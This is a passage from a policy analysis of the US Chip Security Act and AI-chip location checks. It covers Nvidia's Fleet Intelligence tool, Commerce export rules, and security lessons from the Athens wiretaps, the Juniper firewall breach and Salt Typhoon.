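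Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long. If the Act became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have until the end of 2027 to require the first mechanisms. It could take until the end of 2028 to study stronger ones and until the end of 2030 to require them, though it wouldn't have to require them. The original timetable would have ended a year earlier and obliged Commerce to require the stronger mechanisms.

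The clause on kill switches appears in both the July 2025 draft and the June 2026 amendment, so the committee's text very probably had it too. Under the June wording, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The clause would not forbid a kill switch. A neighbouring clause leaves the department's other export-control powers unchanged, so Commerce might still try to require one under those.

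Other limits in the June amendment protect the industry. Commerce would not have to order location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so any pings would probably rely on software or firmware. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, chips not meant for data centres, or companies such as TSMC that manufacture chips but do not design them. Commerce could also waive any requirement if it found, among other things, that the mechanisms put an undue burden on American competitiveness, but it would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days in advance.

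Huizenga credited the longer deadlines to both industry feedback and technical advice from the Trump administration. Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened them, which is plausible but incomplete.

### The case for the bill and the objection that it can't be done

At the committee meeting, supporters talked mostly about China. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the chairman, Brian Mast, argued that a country exporting advanced chips needs to be confident that they will not reach the Chinese military. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, expected the bill to make smuggling harder and protect American jobs. Moolenaar and Huizenga also tied the bill to President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Moolenaar said it would carry out the part of the plan on location verification.

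Some of this describes the bill of May 2025 better than the version the committee passed. The same is true of FDD Action's summary, which said the bill required chip manufacturers to adopt "technical security measures". Under the committee's text, Commerce could choose such measures, but it could also accept in-person inspections instead.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade group, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

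"New" is fair, and so is "untested" if it means that nobody has run a ping-based system across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners might cheat. "Infeasible" is harder to defend, because audits would satisfy the bill and exporters already carry out inspections. The bill also limits Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. The association's stronger point may be that companies would not know which mechanism they had to provide until Commerce published its rule. Under the June amendment, the proposed rule could come only three months before the final one.

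The cost to industry is also uncertain. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend $12 million up to 2031, mainly on ten employees to write rules, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The breakdown doesn't list landmark servers, and ten people with those duties could hardly inspect data centres around the world, so exporters or their customers would probably pay for the checks.

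The same estimate puts the bill's cost to private companies below $214 million a year, the threshold for a major mandate. But it counts only the cost to companies that do not need a licence and would have to supply information on request. It leaves out the bill's main expense, the cost of meeting the conditions attached to export licences, because these conditions do not legally count as mandates when nobody has a right to a licence.

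The office also expects Commerce to deny more export licences under the Act. That is hard to reconcile with the greater flexibility promised in the original text, at least in the early years.

### Nvidia's private answer

In November 2026, however, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions about the bill. They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it.

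Foster, the bill's leading Democrat in the House, has an interest in showing that it is practical, but his account is believable because Nvidia was already offering Fleet Intelligence by then. However, the measures Nvidia said it could carry out include facility inspections and company declarations as well as pings, and Foster did not report Nvidia saying that pings would defeat a determined smuggler. Nvidia's claim that it can track its customers' chips is therefore compatible with the association's claim that nobody has tested tracking against people who want to hide their chips.

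Foster did not ask why Nvidia had not adopted such measures voluntarily. He plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. If the chip itself enforced the licence, as in Petrie's design, the law would move from reporting on chips to disabling them.

### Where the Act stands in Congress

The committee voted 42 to 0 for the bill, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Even a unanimous committee vote does not bring a bill to the floor, so sponsors often try to attach smaller bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill that Congress almost always passes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) shows that Huizenga had already drafted the Chip Security Act as an amendment in August 2025, apparently for the previous year's defence bill. It did not become law then.

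The House passed its version of the new defence bill on 22 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). By October, the two chambers were reconciling their texts, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In mid-November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's version. Rehman wrote on 18 November that negotiations were continuing and the final text was due in December.

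As of 5 December, no Act of Congress required location checks. Their chances of becoming compulsory also depend on disputes unrelated to chips. For example, negotiators have to settle a contested measure on voter eligibility in the House's defence bill.

### The Commerce Department's rule

Meanwhile the Commerce Department used powers it already had. On 16 November 2026 BIS announced a 132-page rule on AI chips in foreign data centres. It was an "interim final rule", which let the department skip the usual public comment period.

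The rule targets Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, a practice that location checks cannot prevent. At the Senate hearing in December, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). BIS wants to stop companies based in "countries of concern" from training advanced models on American chips rented abroad. Data centres and exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect owners from those countries.

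The rule also restricts exports to data centres in more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce considers diversion especially likely in these five countries. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a licence.

These are legal controls that depend on paperwork, but they could still spread location checks. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems and has a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the rule was "another hurdle" for honest customers and risked "vilifying an entire region". But Rudometkin also said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped customers get approval. The government can offer a licence in return for accepting a check, much as the Clinton administration offered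 easier exports for products with the Clipper Chip. Here, though, a company in Malaysia that wants advanced American chips now has to get the licence.

### Nvidia's announcement and Huang's testimony

Nvidia announced on 30 November that foreign "neoclouds", the specialist AI cloud providers, would have to use Fleet Intelligence. It said customers could use the tool to prove their chips' identity and location in BIS audits, and that it would continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia also promised to apply the remote-access rules worldwide and backed legislation to give them a firmer legal basis.

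The measures came the day before House lawmakers were due to question Nvidia's chief executive, and the timing was not accidental. He had been in a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed employee whom US officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the measures were a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

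Nvidia's plan to make tracking a condition for a whole class of customers weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible. The plan does not go as far as a law could, because Nvidia chose which customers to include and can change the condition whenever it likes. Neoclouds are a sensible place to start because they rent chips to others, but the requirement does not cover a shell company that buys servers from a reseller and never claims to be a cloud provider.

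On 3 December Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, one of the committees that would receive Commerce's reports under the Chip Security Act. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He offered Fleet Intelligence as part of the solution, and said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China.

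That defence depends on what Nvidia believed, and Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged it on that point. She accused Huang of misleading the public with earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. Huang denied lying and said he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

By Huang's account, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after visits to its data centres left the impression that the company did not want inspectors to look at "some of the boxes". The visits raised a suspicion that paperwork alone might not have raised, but they did not establish what was in the boxes or whether any chips were missing. With pings, Nvidia would have known which chips were not responding, whatever the owner chose to show visitors.

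## Would controls in chips create the security holes that interception systems did?

Opponents of the Chip Security Act also argue that it would make chips less safe for their users, including Americans. They reason from telephone and internet networks. A system that lets police listen to a call checks only a password, a key or a command, not whether the police actually gave the order. Anyone who steals the key or rewrites the check can therefore listen too, even if the builders are honest and the courts supervise every wiretap properly. The function also has to be in every switch or chip, because nobody knows in advance which ones officials will need, so a single flaw can expose all of them.

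In 2000, the IETF's leaders gave similar reasons for refusing to design wiretapping features. Those reasons were mostly predictions, which can now be checked against the record.

### The Athens wiretaps

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed software on telephone switches at Vodafone Greece. For about seven months the switches could copy the calls of roughly 100 people to mobile phones the intruders controlled. The targets included the prime minister, several ministers, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair*, reconstructed the method largely from testimony to the Greek parliament.

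Ericsson, which made the switches, had written two programs for lawful wiretaps. One copied a call and sent the copy to the police. Staff entered each court order in the other, and auditors could compare that list with the wiretaps actually running. Vodafone received the copying program in a routine upgrade in early 2003 but had not bought the program for managing orders. Its switches could therefore tap phones but lacked the records that would have exposed an unauthorised tap.

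The intruders altered 29 blocks of the switches' software so they could start taps directly. They kept their list of numbers in a separate part of the memory and changed the commands that showed technicians which software was running. The scheme was discovered only because one switch began producing errors in January 2005, when text messages from another operator failed to arrive. Ericsson found the unauthorised software in March. Vodafone removed it at once, which probably warned the intruders, and Prevelakis and Spinellis could not establish who they were. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million.

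The intruders got into the network by other means, either by breaking in or with an insider's help, and the interception program then saved them much of the work of building a wiretap. Spinellis's *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* reports how two security researchers interpreted the case. Matt Blaze, who had found the weakness in Clipper, thought it showed that interception functions attract abuse. Steven Bellovin agreed but also emphasised logging and procedures, which Vodafone had badly neglected.

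The most worrying detail for chips may be that Vodafone was not yet using the function. If a manufacturer built a shut-off into every chip and promised to use it only on smuggled ones, chips in German hospitals and Texan data centres would still contain it.

### Juniper's firewalls

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, disclosed that someone had put unauthorised code into the software for some of its firewalls. One change added a hidden password that gave anyone who knew it control of the firewall. Another let an eavesdropper decrypt the private connections that the firewalls were supposed to protect. Some of the affected versions dated from 2012.

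Outside researchers traced the second change to Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers that the NSA had designed. Encryption needs random numbers that nobody else can predict. Dual EC relies on a fixed value, and whoever chooses that value in a certain way can predict the numbers it produces. Cryptographers had pointed this out in 2007, and many suspect that the NSA intended it. Juniper had replaced the standard value with its own, and the intruders then replaced Juniper's with another, presumably chosen so that they could predict the output.

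The Juniper case is only indirect evidence about lawful interception systems, because the company's firewalls did not contain one. But it shows how little an intruder may need to change when a design already depends on one secret. Offline licensing would have a similar weak point, because each chip's firmware would contain the public key it uses to check licences. Someone inside the manufacturer who replaced that key with their own before the company signed the firmware could then issue licences.

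### Salt Typhoon

The largest case is also the most recent. In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several American telecoms companies (CISA 2024). The hackers had stolen customers' call records, obtained the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. Such information could help China work out which of its agents the FBI was watching.

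Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* goes further and reports that several of the intrusions reached the systems that carriers maintain for court-authorised surveillance. It says that the Salt Typhoon hackers sometimes entered with stolen passwords and then moved through the network to other systems. As in Greece, the intruders seem to have used or stolen from the interception systems once they were inside. The official statement does not say that the hackers started wiretaps of their own.

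Estimates of how many companies were hacked differ. ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing contests House Salt Typhoon report as Congress weighs a wider cleanup* counts at least nine American telecoms companies, while SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) refers to hundreds of companies, including AT&T and Verizon. The larger figure probably includes victims in other industries and countries, since an advisory from CISA (2025) and its foreign partners describes overlapping attacks across several continents. T-Mobile noticed the hackers early and largely escaped. Its security chief and three colleagues removed them from one data centre by cutting a cable.

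In February 2026 an FBI official, Michael Machtinger, said the threat was "still very much ongoing", according to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026). A House investigation published that August found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment in American data centres after losing permission to offer services. One carrier's network appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, according to DiMolfetta's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026). The committee did not allege that the carriers' staff took part, and a Chinese state researcher objected that it had not shown a causal link.

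Interception law probably explains only part of the damage. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the US government had received a warning four years earlier about "perilous" security weaknesses in US telecoms networks. Carriers keep call records for billing, so hackers could have stolen those even if no law had required wiretapping systems. The court-ordered requests, however, exist only because of surveillance.

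### The "new Clipper Chip"

In early August 2025, after the Chinese authorities had questioned the security of its chips, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which has become the best-known case against chip controls. The post denies that Nvidia's chips contain any of the three and argues that building them in would be "a gift to hackers" because one flaw could compromise or shut down a whole system. It compares a kill switch to a remote control for a car's parking brake that the dealer keeps after selling the car.

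Nvidia lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the systems that contain its processors. Most of these do not use the data-centre chips that the Chip Security Act covers, so the list exaggerates what the bill would put at risk. But hospitals and airlines also depend on software that runs in data centres.

The post argues against kill switches and secret back doors, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy extends the argument to location checks, which the post does not discuss. American and allied customers would get the same chips, so an attacker who found a flaw in the location mechanism might learn where sensitive government and military systems keep their chips. If the mechanism could also disable chips, the attacker could disable them too, and people might die if equipment that relied on them had no backup. Older chips might keep the flaw even after the rules changed.

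The Center was criticising the bill as introduced. The later changes weaken its argument about kill switches more than its argument about location data. Even with chips inside the United States exempt, a manufacturer might well put the same firmware in all its chips, because maintaining two versions costs more.

Nvidia and the Center both cite the Clipper Chip but misdescribe its flaw. Blaze found a way for users to block police access, which did not give anyone else access. Nvidia says the flaws could have let malicious parties tamper with the software, and the Center says Blaze's discovery "allowed unauthorized access" through the back door. Clipper's escrowed keys would have been a better example of the danger, although nobody is known to have stolen any.

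The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, rejects the comparison. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* offers three differences between Clipper and a ping-based location check:

- Clipper needed new hardware, while a software update could add the location check.
- Clipper let officials read private messages, but a location check exposes neither the data nor the computation on a chip.
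- Clipper used a secret cipher, whereas companies would run the location checks openly and tell the government only if they found evidence of diversion or tampering.

The second difference is the most important, because a mechanism designed never to handle the data cannot leak it. The group adds that a location check could not slow or stop a chip, even one that had moved to a forbidden country. The other two differences are weaker. Vodafone's wiretapping program also arrived in a software update, so avoiding new hardware does not make a function safe. Openness would depend on whether the Commerce Department required companies to publish the code that answers the pings.

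The group also claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches, but the clause it quotes neither forbids kill switches nor mentions back doors.

### What an intruder would gain from each mechanism

The two sides often argue about different mechanisms. The table compares four of them, assuming an intruder has taken over the servers, keys or software that operate each one.

| Mechanism | What the intruder could do | What happens if it fails by accident |
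|---|---|---|
| **Timed ping** | Learn roughly where chips are, hide diverted chips, or raise false alarms | An honest owner may have to explain a missing reply, but the chip keeps working |
| **Owner-run telemetry** | See how heavily companies use their chips, and falsify reports | The owner loses monitoring data, but the chip keeps working |
| **Offline licence** | License smuggled chips, or withhold renewals from honest owners | Chips stop or slow down as their licences run out |
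| **Remote kill switch** | Shut down every chip that the command can reach | Working chips stop at once, perhaps permanently |

A ping reveals little by itself. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says it would locate a chip to within about 50 miles, which is too imprecise to identify a building. The register used to check the pings would be far more valuable to a spy, because it has to list each chip's owner and expected location. The operator could reduce this risk by storing only a country or region for each chip, but inspectors would then need to get the address from the owner.

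The software that answers pings also adds some risk, because any program that accepts messages from outside can contain a bug that lets an attacker into the server. The Fund says the software would use existing attestation channels and so introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities. That may be true, but it doesn't rule out bugs in the software. The danger would be greatest for data centres that deliberately stay off the internet. The bill allows audits instead of pings, which would avoid this risk.

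Telemetry reveals more. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, for example, collects data on how busy each chip is, its temperature and power use, and the condition of its links. The Fund itself notes that power use could reveal when a company trains its models. A central service that holds such data for many competing companies would attract spies and commercial rivals. Salt Typhoon's theft of call records is a fair parallel, since those records also showed patterns of activity but not the contents of conversations.

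Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence software is read-only, meaning it cannot change the settings of the machine it monitors. This protects customers only if they are running the genuine program. In 2020 intruders hid malicious code in an update to a widely used network-monitoring product from SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Nvidia publishes the source code for the software that runs on customers' machines, which lets them check what it collects and would make a similar attack harder to hide.

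With offline licensing, an intruder can affect whether chips run at all. A thief who stole the regulator's signing key could license smuggled chips and also harm honest owners. Chips in Petrie's design accept a licence only if its number is higher than the previous one's, so a false licence with the highest possible number would make a chip reject every later licence. The thief would first have to trick the owner into installing it. Petrie proposes that several regulators sign each licence, which would make both attacks harder.

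An accident would do less damage to honest owners if licences lasted longer. Suppose the office that issues licences is out of action for a week, chips run constantly, renewals are spread evenly over time, and owners renew only at the last moment. Every chip would stop before the office reopened if licences lasted six days, but only about 8% would if they lasted three months. RAND's gentler version, which slows unlicensed chips instead of stopping them, would do little to keep a hospital's software working.

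A remote kill switch gives everyone much less time to react. An intruder who could send the command to 100,000 chips at $30,000 each could hold about $3 billion of equipment to ransom, and a hostile state might disable them at the start of a war. Smugglers could also block the command or keep their chips off the internet. Honest owners mostly stay connected, so the switch would work better against them than against smugglers.

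Manufacturers already have a related power, because chips accept firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Someone who stole Nvidia's signing key could write an update that disabled its chips. But owners can normally decide when to install an update and try it on a few machines first, which a kill switch would not let them do.

The interception cases count most heavily against remote kill switches, because both designs let an outsider act against the system's owner or users without their agreement. However, the intruders in Greece and the United States listened or stole data, and are not known to have shut anything down. Requiring several signatures, a delay and a way to reverse a shutdown command would reduce the danger but not remove it. The cases also count against offline licensing, but less strongly, because chips would stop gradually and owners would know which licences they held.

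The precedent of interception systems applies much less to timed pings, which give an intruder no command to misuse and almost nothing to read. The register of chips needs strong protection, as do the customer lists that manufacturers already keep. Usage reports pose an intermediate risk, which depends on how much they reveal about a model and its training data.

### Does Nvidia's tracking tool contradict its post?

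In December 2025 Nvidia announced the service that became Fleet Intelligence, calling it "opt-in" and repeating that its chips had no kill switches or back doors. On 6 November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that computing providers in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. By the end of the month Nvidia had announced it would require the tool for all neoclouds outside the United States. Its use had been largely voluntary until then, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*.

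This does not break the promise in the post's title. The tool cannot turn a chip off, and it is hard to call it a back door or spyware when customers install it themselves and can read its code. But the post defended software such as phone-finding features because it was optional and under the user's control. A neocloud that has to run Fleet Intelligence knows about the monitoring but has not freely chosen it, and the companies that rent its chips may not know that data about their use goes to Nvidia.

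Nvidia could still argue consistently that its own tool is safer than one designed to satisfy a law, because the company can fix flaws quickly without waiting for a regulator. It would have more difficulty arguing that checking a chip's location is itself a security hole, since its tool, Fleet Intelligence, does this and collects much more data. The warning in Nvidia's post about single points of failure also applies to Fleet Intelligence, which sends data from many companies' chips to one service that Nvidia runs.

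## Who can refuse a control, and would foreign buyers turn to other chips?

Network operators could have refused New IP more easily than cloud providers can refuse Fleet Intelligence. An operator could have kept using today's protocol at no cost, while a cloud provider has to accept Fleet Intelligence or buy its chips from another company.

### How a protocol spreads, and how a chip does

A new internet protocol needs many independent organisations to adopt it. Equipment makers have to build it into routers, software companies have to support it, and the owners of more than 60,000 networks have to turn it on. Any of them can wait, because the old protocol still works and the new one is of little use until others adopt it. Adoption is therefore slow even when hardly anyone objects. The IETF published its main IPv6 specification in 1998, and only about half of Google's users connect over IPv6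 today.

An AI accelerator depends on far fewer companies. TSMC made more than 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Nvidia and AMD dominate sales of AI chips in the United States and much of the world, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Google and Amazon also design accelerators, but there are still only a handful of important designers outside China.

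| | New internet protocol | Control in an AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| **Who designs it** | A standards body, in which one sound objection can hold up the work | Engineers at one company |
| **Who builds it** | Many makers of equipment and software | The designer, in firmware, or TSMC if the circuits have to change |
| **Who has to accept it** | Thousands of network operators | Buyers who want the chip |
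| **What refusing costs** | Little, because the old protocol still works | The chip itself, or its updates and warranty |

A badly designed control could spread widely if the chip that contains it is good, because a buyer cannot take Nvidia's fast processor and leave out a control in its signed firmware. Intel's serial number reached Pentium III buyers in this way, despite the boycott. Engineers often expect that nobody will adopt a bad design, which is reasonable for protocols because operators can take the useful parts and ignore the rest, as they did with IPsec.

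A chip company can set conditions for its buyers without a law or a standard. In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). This rule applied to customers, and nothing in the chip enforced it, but Nvidia used the same power over its buyers later that month when it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds.

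It is harder to impose a control on Nvidia's largest customers. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, two unnamed direct customers accounted for 39% of its revenue. Either could probably get a control changed by threatening to delay an order, though direct customers include companies that build servers for others. A small provider in Thailand has no such influence. The Chip Security Act already has easier terms for big buyers, since American cloud companies that run their own data centres could satisfy it with a declaration. The companies best able to resist a bad control may therefore get a lighter version and have little reason to fight the one imposed on everyone else.

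A government can also refuse, by keeping the chips out of its market.

### China and the H20

The H20 is a weakened AI chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export limits. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks", Fortune (2025) reported. The regulator also asked for supporting documents and cited Chinese laws on network security, data security and personal information, according to China Daily (2025).

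The regulator gave two main grounds for summoning Nvidia, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. It said that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It did not identify a flaw in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, then published its post against kill switches in both English and Chinese, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports.

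CSIS treats the episode as an early example of the backlash that built-in security features can cause. But nobody had shown that the H20 contained such a feature. The Chip Security Act, then a two-month-old bill in Congress, had been enough to give Beijing an argument. The timing also suggests that Beijing had other motives, because Washington had lifted its restriction on H20 sales only weeks earlier.

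Chinese pressure soon extended beyond the H20. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that Beijing had ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, an order that applied to every foreign supplier regardless of what its chips could report.

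In January 2026 the United States eased its rules for the H200, a much more powerful chip, and it later approved sales to ten Chinese companies. This time Beijing held back. In July officials told leading AI companies that they could apply to buy H200s if they said how many they wanted and why. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that the total might be below 200,000. Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) reports that analysts saw this as temporary relief for a shortage of training chips, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

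The first chips arrived in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval.

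The stockpile figure comes from two unnamed people and may be too high. At $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion. Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October, though sales in earlier quarters could explain some of the difference. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping these products to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

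### Huawei and other Chinese suppliers

Chinese buyers have more domestic chips to choose from than they did in 2025. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier, giving it 34% of the market. Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, giving it 28% of the market. Alibaba's chip company T-Head had 7%, and Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon together had 12%.

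In June the research firm Bernstein predicted that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market would fall to about 8% for the whole year. That looks much too low beside IDC's count, in which China bought about 2 million chips in the first half, 678,000 of them Nvidia's. Even if Nvidia sold nothing after June, China would have to buy about 8.5 million chips in the year for Nvidia's share to be that low. Bernstein may have been measuring something else, such as revenue.

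Market share is also a poor measure of how good the chips are. Huawei's Ascend 950 series is roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures, according to ABC News. But AsiaOne reports that Chinese chips still lack some of the H200's capabilities, especially for training models with Nvidia's software. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) likewise found Nvidia ahead in training the most advanced models, even though domestic suppliers had passed half of the Chinese market. Beijing seems to agree, since it wanted companies to use Chinese processors mainly for running models and allowed them some H200s for training.

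Huawei has also relied partly on foreign manufacturing. It allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS. Demand for AI chips in China still exceeds supply, so Huawei has few to spare for customers abroad.

### Was it distrust?

Most of the evidence on Nvidia's decline in China points to causes other than buyers' suspicion that its chips track them.

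Jensen Huang says Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls, and Bernstein put its share at about 40% in 2025. Huang was arguing for fewer limits on exports, so his figure may be too high. American rules had kept Nvidia's best chips out of China since 2022, long before the Chip Security Act or the summons. By the time Washington allowed H200 sales to China, Beijing was promoting domestic chips. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) attributes Nvidia's retreat to geopolitics and China's drive for self-reliance. The Straits Times does mention cybersecurity as a reason for limiting H200 purchases, alongside protecting China's chip industry.

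Chinese companies do not act as if they fear a hidden off switch in Nvidia's chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. The government's rules also allow Nvidia's chips to be used for training China's best models, which is hard to explain if officials believed that Americans could disable them.

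Distrust and industrial policy partly overlap, however. A country that relies on American chips can lose access to new ones when Washington refuses a licence, and a kill switch would let Washington stop the ones it already has. Both are reasons to buy from Huawei. If Congress required location checks, the Chinese regulator could point to an actual function in the chip, which it could not do in 2025. Supporters of the Chip Security Act might not mind losing sales in China, since they want to keep the most advanced chips out of the country anyway, but they would mind losing customers in Malaysia or Germany.

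### Encryption exports in the 1990s

Foreign customers had a similar reason to avoid American products in the 1990s, when export rules limited most encryption software to 40-bit keys. The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of computer company executives, estimated that the United States could lose as much as $60 billion in revenue and 200,000 jobs by 2000 because of the limits. In 1996, the National Research Council gave a more cautious estimate of at least a few hundred million dollars a year in lost sales.

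Competitors did appear. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 167 of which used strong algorithms. The count showed that foreign buyers had alternatives, but not how many had switched. Some customers kept the American product and replaced only its weak encryption. Brokat, a German company, sold banks a program that added strong encryption to connections from ordinary American browsers, and a free Australian program called Fortify upgraded the encryption in Netscape's browser.

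The predicted collapse did not happen. American software companies grew quickly through the decade, and Microsoft and Netscape still supplied nearly all the world's browsers at the end of it. This suggests that companies overstated how readily customers would leave. The evidence is imperfect, because the government loosened the limits in stages from 1996, and sales might have grown even faster without them.

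Lotus Notes, an office email system, is a closer parallel to a chip control. From 1996 its export version used 64-bit keys but encrypted 24 bits of each key so that only the NSA could recover them, which left the NSA just 40 bits to guess. Lotus had announced the arrangement publicly, yet in 1997 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* embarrassed the Swedish authorities by reporting that members of parliament and tax officials were using the software. The report damaged trust, but Notes remained one of the leading business email systems. So even when a control is disclosed to the buyer, the people who use the product may not know about it, and they may be alarmed when they find out.

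The government announced in September 1999 that it would lift most of the limits, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies could then export strong encryption to most countries after a single technical review. Foreign competition was only one of the reasons. A majority of the House had co-sponsored a bill to end the limits, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court had ruled that restricting the publication of encryption code violated free speech. The policy change is therefore poor evidence of how many sales companies had lost because of the limits.

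CSIS makes a similar argument from the Clipper Chip, writing that American companies suffered commercial losses while European and Asian firms offered alternatives. It gives no figures, and so few Clipper phones were sold that the chip could hardly have cost the industry much directly. The export limits are better evidence because they affected products that people around the world wanted.

Chip controls are harder to escape than browser controls were. A German bank could fix an American browser with a small program, but a buyer cannot fix an accelerator's firmware with another company's product. To escape the control, the buyer has to replace the chip and adapt the software written for it. Fewer buyers are therefore likely to leave at first, but those who do may not come back, because they will have spent so much on the change.

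### Buyers in Asia, the Gulf and Europe

CSIS warns that location checks could push governments and companies in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe towards other suppliers. It compares the checks with the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland had reconsidered or decided against, partly out of concern that the United States could control it through its software. Cost and a wish for independence also influenced those decisions, so the comparison does not show how much the software concern mattered. CSIS expects companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit, but does not name an accelerator that could replace Nvidia's.

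The Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade group, thinks Chinese companies would advertise their chips as "tracking-free". It argues in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that allies already worry about American technology, although it calls those worries unfounded. The council represents companies that sell the technology and would have to comply with the Act, so it has a reason to exaggerate, but it also knows something about what customers tell its members.

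Supporters reply that verification would open markets. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that six companies told congressional leaders in June 2026 that it would bring faster export approvals and larger sales. Supporters say exporters could then sell to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia with less fear that the chips would go on to China. One of the six companies, GeoComply, has a commercial interest in verification because its business is verifying customers' locations.

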